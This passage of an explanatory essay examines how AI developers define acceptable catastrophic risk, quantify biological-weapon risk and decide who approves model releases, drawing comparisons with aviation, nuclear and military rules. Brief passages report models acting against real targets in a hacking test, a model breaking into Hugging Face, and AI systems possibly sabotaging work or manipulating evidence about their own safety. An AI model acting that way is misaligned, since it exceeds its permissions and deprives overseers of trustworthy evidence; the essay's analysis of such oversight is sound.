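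Other results were less reassuring. On questions about engineering harmless organisms, the model scored 0.603, compared with 0.14 for people with PhDs. It passed the upper threshold on three of six computational biology tasks and the lower threshold on all six. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4.6 could not provide the help described in its threshold for novel weapons. The specialists who had questioned the model found it quick and well read, but bad at telling valuable ideas from implausible ones. The conclusion may well be right, but Anthropic calls the link between the engineering questions and its threshold unclear, so a reader can't work out which combination of scores would have changed the decision.

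High scores on biorisk evaluations can exaggerate the danger. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* discusses a test in which a model must find errors that the designers inserted into public laboratory protocols. A real attacker could look up the correct protocol without the model's help.

Low scores can also mislead if the testers did not elicit the model's best performance. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, examines an RNA sequence design task. The reviewers estimate that the human participants had two to ten times the resources that Anthropic gave the model. They agree that Mythos 5.1 probably falls below the threshold for novel weapons, but note that the decision depended heavily on expert judgement, possibly from fewer than ten people, with only three assessing the model's ability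 to help with chemical weapons.

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from AI, argue more generally in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that testers can show that a model has at least a certain ability, but not that it has no more than that. On this view, a developer that treats a model's failure on such tests as proof of safety is more confident than its evidence allows. The objection is strongest against tests of the model alone. A trial with expert users gives better evidence, though different experts, or the same experts with more time, might get more out of the model.

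### Arguments for safety

Partly because tests are so limited, Anthropic now recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that its model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm with known chemical and biological weapons, whether they use the product or steal the model. For novel weapons, the argument must also cover well-resourced attackers.

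The evidence needed grows with the model's abilities. For a weak model, a developer can argue that it could not carry out serious sabotage even if it tried. For a more capable model, the developer has to show that monitoring would catch sabotage, that access limits would contain it, or that the model has no tendency to deceive. Once AI systems do most of the research, they may also produce much of the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic therefore calls for developers to consider whether the systems have manipulated that evidence.

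Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also relied on argument. Before the company made a model generally available, its reviewers had to approve a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, for each critical capability level the model had reached. OpenAI requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, so someone must likewise judge what is sufficient.

This approach can account for evidence that nobody foresaw when writing the policy. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It concedes that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment, and would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Until then, the level of acceptable risk depends on how people interpret words such as "strong" and "significantly". One person could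 call an extra risk of one in a million insignificant, and another could say the same of one in a thousand. Anthropic also presents these standards as recommendations for the whole industry, and it expects to meet them but does not guarantee that it will.

An argument at least gives outsiders something to examine. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, used some unpublished material to review Anthropic's case that the risk from automated research was very low in February. In May it wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." The rating could still have been correct, but in METR's view Anthropic had not met the standard of a strong argument.

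### What "low" means

Anthropic sums up each argument with a verbal rating. The table compares the February ratings with those in the August report, as ai.rud.is and Mowshowitz describe them.

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible |
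| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Readers can see the direction of change but not its size, because "low" could mean twice the risk of "very low" or a hundred times the risk. Mowshowitz, who would call the misalignment risk "medium", notes that these words have no strict definitions, so neither he nor Anthropic can show that the other is wrong.

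The problem becomes worse when several ratings go into one assessment. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's analysis of the August report, sets out how Anthropic breaks the main part of this risk into three kinds of misalignment. One is misalignment that staff already know about. The others are unknown misalignment that appears in most situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each kind:

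risk = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

The total is the sum of the three results. For known misalignment, the probability is high because staff have seen examples, while the other two factors are low. The structure is sensible, but there is no rule for multiplying ratings like "high" and "low". Two low factors multiply to 1 in 100 if "low" means 1 in 10, but to 1 in 10,000 if it means 1 in 100.

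The final rating need not follow from the argument either. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access and without their normal safeguards. The models acted against real targets in ten runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic then raised its misalignment rating to "low", though it maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low". That caution was reasonable, but Anthropic could also lower a rating without changing the argument.

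A rating can also be wrong because a safeguard was not working. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran traffic from its human feedback contractors without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. ai.rud.is reports that this involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off logging of suspicious requests. Anthropic later searched the stored transcripts and found no worrying misuse, but it revised its February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low".

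Anthropic is not obliged to stop at any particular risk rating. Instead, it explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and it does not always aim for the lowest rating. In February, Anthropic doubted that the risk from novel weapons could be reduced to "very low" without an unreasonable burden on society, because blocking every relevant use could hold back beneficial research in the life sciences. This resembles the British approach to tolerable risk, except that British regulators also set an upper limit.

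### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. Koessler and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration sets a maximum probability of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a civil aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. At that rate, an airliner flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years would have about a 1 in 13,000 chance of such a failure.

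Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so manufacturers combine the failure rates of individual parts. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and only the loss of both would bring down the aircraft, the chance of losing both in the same hour is one in ten billion. This holds only if the failures are independent, so engineers look for shared causes, such as a fire that destroys both sets of cables. AI developers, by contrast, have no long record of failure rates for filters and monitors, and one clever attack may defeat several of them.

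Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Its upper level for a site accident that could kill 100 or more people is 1 in 100,000 a year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a goal that applies to an earlier stage of an accident. Damage to a reactor's core should occur less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Core damage does not always release much radiation, because the containment building can hold it in.

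Public regulators set the risk limits for aircraft and power stations, and the companies that profit from them must show that they meet those limits, whereas AI companies mostly set their own. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds, because this means weighing harms to some people against benefits to others. They also note that authorities can consult the public, as the US nuclear regulator did in the 1980s.

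### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues recommended that AI companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use that figure to help choose their capability thresholds. To connect the two, analysts use a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI model's abilities to a harm. With it, they find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down. Koessler and colleagues do not propose that companies copy aviation directly. In day-to-day decisions, a company mainly compares its models with the capability thresholds, which are easier to assess than risk.

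GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives an example of such a model. Its six parameters include how many people have the means and intent, how often they would succeed, how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die. The estimates come from past attacks, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts. Under one set of assumptions about AI's abilities, the yearly chance of a lone attacker starting an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent.

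Suppose a regulator allowed AI to add at most 0.1 percentage points to that yearly chance. The model implies an increase of 0.85 points without safeguards, so the safeguards would have to prevent at least 88 percent of it. A developer could then test whether its filters and access limits were that effective. Without this hypothetical limit, there would be no reason to require 88 percent rather than 50 or 99.

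Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for setting a risk threshold. A threshold can bring a company's conduct closer to what society would accept and help the company spend its safety budget consistently across dangers. It commits the company to acting on its estimates and makes it harder to decide after the fact that a high estimate is tolerable. It leaves the company free to replace a safeguard with a better one, because the limit applies to the harm and not to a particular method.

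They want risk thresholds to inform decisions without settling them automatically, because they take the objections to strict limits seriously. Estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable, and a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. General-purpose models have so many uses that analysts can easily miss an important route to harm. Someone also has to decide how much weight to give benefits, the cost of safeguards and uncertainty.

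The most serious of these objections is that risk estimates are unreliable, but this applies to capability thresholds too. A company that chooses a capability threshold assumes that the risk below it is acceptable. If the company has not estimated that risk, the assumption is harder to see and no more reliable. Estimates can also be manipulated, which is a better reason for caution and a reason to have someone other than the developer make or check them.

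### An estimate for novel biological weapons

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic made a rare attempt to put numbers on a catastrophic risk. In February, it had described three steps to a disaster involving a novel weapon: a well-resourced group would have to try to design the weapon, succeed, and then use it or release it by accident. Anthropic called the whole sequence "highly unlikely" at the time. In August, it gave a range for each step, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

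| Step, per decade | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| A given actor makes an attempt | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Someone uses or releases the weapon | 5% | 20% |
| All three steps, for one actor | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Reported total | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |

The fourth row is the product of the first three. Both reported totals are ten times that product, which would fit ten possible actors, though that number is inferred from the arithmetic. The high end is equivalent to about 0.2 percent a year.

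The steps' probabilities can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent, as long as each probability assumes that the previous step has happened. Adding the actors' probabilities also introduces little error at this scale. If ten independent actors each have a 1 in 500 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1.98 percent, almost exactly the reported 1 in 50. If rival states copied one another's programmes, their decisions would not be independent. With the same individual probabilities, the chance of at least one disaster would then be somewhat lower, and the chance of several would be higher.

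Differences between the actors are a bigger problem. Suppose nine weak groups each have a 1 percent chance of trying and a 1 percent chance of succeeding, and one capable state has a 50 percent chance of each. The average for each step is 5.9 percent, well within Anthropic's ranges. If the chance of use is 10 percent, multiplying the averages gives a total of 0.35 percent per decade for the ten actors. Calculating each actor's risk separately and adding the results gives 2.5 percent, about seven times as much, because the actor most likely to try is also the most likely to succeed.

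The figure for attempts also depends on what counts as an attempt. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such a programme may not be trying to create something far worse than COVID-19, so a low figure could still be right. But if three of the ten actors were certain to try, those three alone would bring the total to between 1 in 670 and 1 in 17 per decade, and the low end would be 30 times Anthropic's. Mowshowitz thinks the ranges for attempts and use are too low, particularly given the history of accidents.

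How much AI help the estimate assumes also matters. Mowshowitz asks whether the chance of success should depend on that help, and how many attempts each actor could make. If AI doubled every actor's chance of success, the high end of the estimate would rise from 1 in 50 to 1 in 25, and AI would be responsible for half the total. If AI instead let 100 groups attempt what only ten can now, the high end would be about 18 percent. An estimate made for today's groups could therefore become far too low even if the groups' intentions did not change.

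Whether even the existing range counts as "low" depends on the standard. Anthropic calculates that a 1 percent yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected losses, and it expects a novel weapon to do at least ten times as much damage. A 0.2 percent yearly chance of ten times the damage would double that expected loss. At the low end of the range, the expected loss would be 400 times smaller.

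The same risk can fall within one nuclear limit and far exceed another. If the weapon killed 2 percent of the world's population, about 160 million people, and the chance of this were 0.2 percent a year, each person's risk of death would be 1 in 25,000 a year. That falls in the middle band that ONR may tolerate. But the yearly chance of the event would be 200 times ONR's upper level for an accident killing 100 or more people. The nuclear limit applies to one site, while Anthropic's figures cover weapons programmes around the world, so the comparison does not prove that any one model is unacceptable, but it does show why a criterion for catastrophic risk has to count mass deaths separately from the risk to an individual.

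Mowshowitz also objects to treating the high end as a worst case, since the description of the threat may be wrong. This criticism is fair, and he could make it because Anthropic had published its numbers. In February, readers could only agree or disagree that the sequence was "highly unlikely".

### The EU's criteria and safety margin

The EU code of practice lets developers show that they comply with the AI Act, and it requires more structure than a verbal rating. For each major risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control, a developer defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do. The developer may add other measures, including estimates of the risk itself. At least one tier must be one that the current model has not reached, so that the developer decides in advance what would count as more dangerous. The developer must also explain why staying within its criteria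 keeps the risk acceptable.

The developer applies the safety margin when comparing the risk with those criteria. The margin has to allow for abilities that the tests missed, abilities that improve after the assessment, and safeguards that attackers get around or someone disables. At Anthropic, for example, biology classifiers were off for contractor traffic for eleven months.

Suppose a developer puts a model in its dangerous tier if novices using it can complete at least half the steps in a laboratory task. In testing, they complete 35 percent. From past experience, the developer expects that after release, better prompting will add ten percentage points and new tools another ten. That brings the estimate to 55 percent, so the model should get the safeguards for the dangerous tier, even though its test result was below the threshold.

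The code sets no maximum probability of harm and lets developers choose their own tiers and margins. A developer could meet the formal requirements by setting a tier so high that its next few models would not reach it. How strictly the code limits risk in practice therefore depends largely on whether the EU's AI Office, which receives the frameworks, challenges developers' justifications.

### How precise the companies' criteria are

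Before the latest revisions, most companies' safety frameworks had large gaps. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted all the best practices in the group would have scored 54 percent, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall without new science.

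All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining the risk they would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". SaferAI wants each company to state the maximum probability and severity of harm it will accept. It also wants companies to link warning signs to safeguards, so that if a model reaches a given level on a measure of danger, its safeguards must reach a given level on a measure of effectiveness. A company that cannot get its safeguards to that level should pause. If a company doesn't state its tolerance, outsiders can't examine it or notice when the company loosens it.

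SaferAI's own staff helped write the standard behind the criteria for these scores, which measure what companies promised in writing, not how well they managed risk. The study also predates February 2026, when Anthropic completely rewrote its policy. Anthropic (2026) described its new Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The first report gave its overall ratings only in words, and the second added the estimate for novel weapons.

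Developers have understandable reasons for avoiding numbers. Anthropic finds it inherently difficult to connect tests of a model to the threat of novel weapons, and says its methods are unfinished. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, the company said in August that its staff had no consensus on a specific likelihood for automated research. A single figure would hide that disagreement and might look more scientific than it was. Publishing a range with the assumptions behind it would avoid most of this problem.

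Companies also have a less creditable reason to keep their thresholds vague. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although SaferAI notes that what counts as a violation is still unclear. A promise to keep a risk below 1 in 10,000 gives a regulator something definite to enforce, so a company takes on much less legal risk by promising only to keep it "low".

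## Who approves a release and answers for the risk

When a company defines acceptable risk with a word such as "low", the release decision depends heavily on who interprets that word. At the leading developers, this is usually the chief executive or a small group of senior managers, advised by people who work for them.

### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still listed by the company as current in early December 2026, ties approval to the Risk Report. Internal specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's development and release plans can go ahead. Afterwards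 they share the decision, the report and the internal comments with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints directors to the board and whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic.

The board and the Trust must both approve the report themselves only when a comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The type of argument, not the size of the risk, therefore determines who decides. If Anthropic judged a risk to be high but thought the model's benefits outweighed it, the CEO and the officer could approve the report alone. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy, presumably including whether a comparison played a "major role".

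Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months. When it releases a model between reports, as it often does, the officer approves the release on the basis of the company's risk assessments. If the new model is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company must also publish an analysis of it. The policy doesn't require the board to consider a particular model before its public release. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, suggest that Anthropic commit to board approval for models above a certain level of capability, which they expect would add little burden and make the company more accountable. They also complain that Anthropic is in effect "grading its own homework". Anthropic partly addressed this complaint in April 2026, when it gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the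 choice of reviewers.

Whoever decides whether a threshold has been met also influences which checks follow. Outside review is compulsory when a heavily redacted report covers a model that Anthropic itself judges to have crossed the threshold for automated research. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in a share prospectus on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic judged that this model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both can be true. But the rule on outside review refers to models, so a finding about the company's general progress may not trigger it.

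Outsiders may also disagree about when a model crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Reviewers can publish such a disagreement, but Anthropic doesn't have to change its conclusion.

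### OpenAI

OpenAI has the most explicit rule about accepting risk. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the CEO or someone the CEO designates makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks".

Before a release decision, OpenAI staff compile the test results into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI (2025) describes as a cross-functional body, uses the report to judge whether the model has reached a capability threshold. If it has, staff prepare a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose further safeguards or a more limited release.

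The group depends heavily on the executives it advises. They appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who settles any disagreement within the group. The executives can also decide without the group, because it cannot "filibuster". The group may well influence most releases, but it has no formal power in a dispute with the CEO.

OpenAI's board has more formal power than Anthropic's. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. In September 2024, OpenAI gave the committee authority to delay a release. However, models don't need the committee's approval before release, so it can stop a release only if it learns of a problem in time.

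It is less clear who now prepares the assessments. The Financial Times reported the preparedness team's disbandment in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI is also rewriting the framework, which it had expected to update before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. It announced the rewrite on 18 August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), and classified Astra as Critical two weeks later.

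An approval procedure also works only if someone recognises that a model needs it. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would move the first decision from launch to training, and the Hugging Face break-in suggests that it should be made then.

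### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large developers' 2025 frameworks give less detail about who decides. Google DeepMind gave the decision to corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. At Meta, research and product teams assessed the remaining risk, with help from reviewers in other fields as needed, and a "leadership team" approved the model or asked for more work. xAI relied on risk owners but did not identify who gave the final approval.

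| Developer and document | Prepares | Advises | Decides | Can overrule | Is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy of July 2026 | Internal specialists | Other staff, usually some outsiders | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, by withholding approval, if comparison with competitors plays a major role | Board and Trust in all other cases |
| OpenAI, framework of April 2025 | Safety staff | Safety Advisory Group | CEO or designee | Board | Safety and Security Committee, which can also review |
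| Google DeepMind, frameworks of 2025 | Staff who write the safety case | Not specified | Corporate governance bodies | Not specified | Government, in some cases of serious unmitigated risk |
| Meta, framework of February 2025 | Research and product teams | Reviewers from several fields | "Leadership team" | Not specified | Not specified |
| xAI, framework of August 2025 | Risk owners | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

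A company with a gap in the table may still have a procedure in its internal documents, but after an accident an outsider could not tell whose decision had failed. The table covers only these written policies, so it leaves out other powers. For example, a board can normally dismiss a chief executive, though that is a slow and drastic way to stop one release.

### How the US military accepts risk

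The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, requires more senior officials to accept larger risks. Engineers grade each hazard by severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and by probability, from improbable to frequent. A matrix combines the two grades into a risk level of low, medium, serious or high. The manager of a weapons programme may accept low and medium risks. A serious risk goes to the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and a high risk goes to the top acquisition official of the service concerned. The official responsible for that risk level must accept the risk before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard.

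Suppose a fault in a vehicle could kill its driver, which counts as catastrophic, and engineers put the chance of this over the vehicle's life at 1 in 10,000. On the standard's example scale, that probability is "remote" and the risk is serious. If a redesign cuts the chance below 1 in a million, the risk becomes medium and the programme manager can accept it. A manager who wants to keep the decision therefore has a reason to make the vehicle safer, but also to underestimate the danger.

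Anthropic put the chance of a disaster with a novel biological or chemical weapon at between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade. On the same scale, that range runs from serious to high, so a programme manager could not accept the risk at either end. Like the comparison with nuclear limits, this one is rough, because the military scale applies to a single piece of equipment. The scale's top severity category, catastrophic, begins at one death or $10 million of damage, so a crash that kills one driver gets the same grade as a pandemic. An AI developer that copied the system would need to add higher grades and have more senior people approve the risks in them.

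Before an official accepts a serious or high risk, a representative of the equipment's users must formally agree. Soldiers who will ride in a vehicle, for example, have no direct vote, but their representative can refuse.

### How US agencies authorise computer systems

Before a US agency can use a new information system, a senior official must sign an authorisation to operate. The Larkspur record's contents and expiry were modelled on this authorisation. Under NIST's guidance, the authorising official is the only person in the organisation who can accept the system's security and privacy risk. A representative may handle the preparation but may not make or sign the decision. If a breach of the system would do moderate or serious harm, assessors independent of its developers and operators must test its protections.

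The official can authorise a system with known weaknesses. The agency then keeps a plan of action and milestones, which lists each weakness, the work needed to fix it and a completion date. Anthropic left problems with its model's replies about self-harm to be fixed in the training of future models. Under such a plan, that work would have had an owner and a deadline.

Authorising officials typically control a system's budget or run the operation that needs it, so they want it to work and may be under pressure to approve it. NIST accepts this conflict of interest because the same person can then weigh the mission against the risk and has to answer for both. Independent assessors, the official's signature and the authorisation's expiry date guard against bias. Officials also earn no shares or bonus from a system's commercial success, so their conflict is much milder than an AI executive's.

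### Signatures, expiry, consent and dissent

Anthropic and OpenAI say which positions hold the authority to approve a release, so an outsider can usually work out who was responsible. Neither company's rules require a named person to sign a statement accepting a specific risk. US securities law, by contrast, requires a company's chief executive and a majority of its directors to sign the registration statement for a share offering, and they can be personally liable to investors for material falsehoods in it. Anthropic's announcement about its research threshold appeared in a registration statement, but no comparable signature would cover the risk to the public if the threshold had been misjudged.

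Both companies have something close to a renewal. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every publicly deployed model, so each one comes up for assessment again within six months. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It can skip the update if, for example, a model's abilities have not materially changed or a more capable model is due in less than a month. OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold, much as NIST requires events that trigger an early review. However, an AI model stays in service unless someone withdraws it, even if the staff who should review it are busy with the next launch. A federal authorisation with an end date lapses unless someone renews it, so a missed review stops the system.

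None of the five developers' procedures requires the agreement of someone representing the people exposed to the risk. A weapon's users are a defined group with a chain of command, but no company can ask everyone an engineered epidemic might reach. A government is the obvious representative, though it would also have to represent people in other countries.

Anthropic has the more developed arrangements for dissent. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one possible recipient is an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, and Anthropic promises to protect staff who make them. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised reporting policy that also lets employees make informal inquiries about possible violations.

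The reporting channel is not designed for disagreements about judgement, such as an employee's belief that the company followed every step but still accepted too much risk. The employee can instead comment on the draft Risk Report, and the board and the Trust later receive the comments. This is an advantage of Anthropic's procedure, although the comments normally reach the board only after the decision. Since July, Anthropic has had to share the complete report with at least 200 employees, rather than all staff with regular clearance. The company gave a reasonable security argument for the change, but fewer people can now challenge the full evidence.

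At OpenAI, any employee can raise concerns about violations of the framework or how the company applies it, and can ask for a summary of the advisory group's recommendation. The framework has no step for sending a minority opinion to the board. Either company could copy the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure, which lets staff who disagree with a technical decision file a "differing professional opinion". A panel that had no part in the decision then examines the opinion and reports back.

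### What the law requires

By late 2026, the main AI laws in Europe and the United States required developers, in some form, to publish their procedures and assess their risks, but none required them to obtain permission before a release.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Publish | Assess | Permission before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through its code of practice | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Summaries where needed; full documents go to the AI Office | Before release and throughout the model's life | No, but the European Commission can later restrict or recall a model |
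| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | By the method in the developer's own framework | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | No |

The EU code goes furthest in assigning responsibility. A company that signs it divides the work into four roles. A supervisory body, such as a board committee, oversees how the company manages the risk. Executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not also be in charge of research or product development. An internal auditor or similar person checks that the risk management works. The code does not specify which of these people approves a release.

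In October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer. An executive in that position knows the models very well but has a large stake in their success, so a company that makes such an executive the risk's owner needs someone else to act as the code's independent monitor. The code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign it and must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

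OpenAI published its governance framework in May 2026 to explain how it meets these laws, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The governance framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible under California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible under the EU code, and assigns no legal responsibility to individuals. The Irish company's board oversees the risks for EU purposes. For details of how it decides on releases, OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, which gives that board no role. The board therefore has no stated power to stop a release in Europe.

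California's law lets developers choose who decides on a release. A large developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and what internal governance ensures that it does so. The state can penalise a company that doesn't follow the procedure it described, but the company may lawfully adopt one in which the CEO decides alone. The law does more to support dissent, by protecting employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report serious dangers and by requiring large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. Those developers must give their officers and directors a summary of each report at least quarterly.

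The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would still have judged the risk first, but a court could have overturned their judgement. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition of amendments, which removed the prohibition and brought the text close to California's.

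### The case for leaving the decision to executives

Unlike outsiders, executives and their staff can see unpublished test results, internal incidents and safeguard details that would help attackers if made public. They can also act quickly. METR, by contrast, published its view of Anthropic's 15 July models on 5 November, 16 weeks later and four days before the date on the Mythos 5.2 system card. A regulator working at that pace would either hold up every model for months or approve models that their developers had already replaced.

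Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argues more broadly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of AI's risks depends on how carefully developers train a model, how they test its safeguards and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He adds that a careful company at the front of the industry can push others to match it, because recruits and customers favour responsible firms. He writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The restriction of Mythos Preview supports him, and OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra shows that Anthropic's main competitor can do the same.

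Another argument for letting one executive decide is accountability. Everyone knows whom to blame, whereas a committee or a licensing agency can spread responsibility until nobody feels it. This argument would be stronger if the executive had to sign for a stated risk. At present a CEO can take credit for a cautious delay and blame a bad release on the company's process.

### The conflict of interest

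The people who approve a release also profit from it, and the sums are now large. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share offering on 19 November raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. A public statement criticising the company's risk-taking appeared the day before the offering and now has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety led the statement and also publishes the newsletter, so the newsletter's account is not neutral.

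An honest executive who serves only shareholders can still accept too much risk, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a release would earn $500 million and carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that costs the world $10 trillion. The expected damage is $1 billion. A company worth $1.5 trillion would have an expected loss of only $150 million, so its shareholders would have an expected gain of $350 million. For society, the release is worthwhile only if it brings other people at least $500 million in benefits. Insurance and lawsuits make companies pay for ordinary accidents, but they can't do so for a disaster this large, since no firm could pay for all the damage.

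Both companies have structures meant to counter this pressure. The trustees of Anthropic's Trust own no shares in the company. Under terms OpenAI agreed to with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, its directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they deal with safety and security. But under the companies' own policies, most releases don't need the consent of the Trust or the board.

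Two departures in the autumn of 2026 give some idea of how insiders see these arrangements. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, as the Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (September 2026). The same issue includes no rebuttal on Anthropic's behalf as direct as OpenAI's in the later case, but it does include the personal view of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, but judged current models to be low-risk. Amodei's November essay is the closest thing to a response from Anthropic's leadership. He concedes that the company has made many mistakes, maintains that its record supports its strategy, and writes that it would stop if it no longer believed AI could be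 built safely.

*OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Its delay of Astra and its decision on GPT-6.1 are consistent with that reply.

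Robinson's testimony is more relevant to approvals, because the person in charge of the safety reports sees how a company turns test results into a public case for release. But the charge of a broken culture is general and does not identify a model that OpenAI should have held back. People who resign in protest are also more critical than average, while those who stay often own shares, which gives them a reason to think well of the company. The departures suggest that some well-placed staff did not trust the internal channels to change the outcome, and such distrust weakens any procedure that relies on employees to speak up.

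The arguments about knowledge and conflict of interest can both be right, because they concern different parts of the decision. Executives know enough to describe a model, estimate its risks and propose a release, but their conflict of interest makes them a poor choice to make the final decision on how much risk other people should bear. Federal agencies let an official with a stake in the outcome sign the approval, but only after an independent assessment and usually for a limited time. There is a good case for adding someone who can refuse a release when the risks are catastrophic, because the company's possible losses are then so much smaller than the public's.

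Amodei wants legislation that requires risk assessments, audits and evaluators who work inside companies with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. These measures would remove much of the executives' advantage in knowledge, but access does not give an evaluator the power to stop a release. Williams and Freund's proposal for board approval would also be quicker to adopt, since Anthropic could change its policy without waiting for a legislature.

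## How separately accepted risks add up

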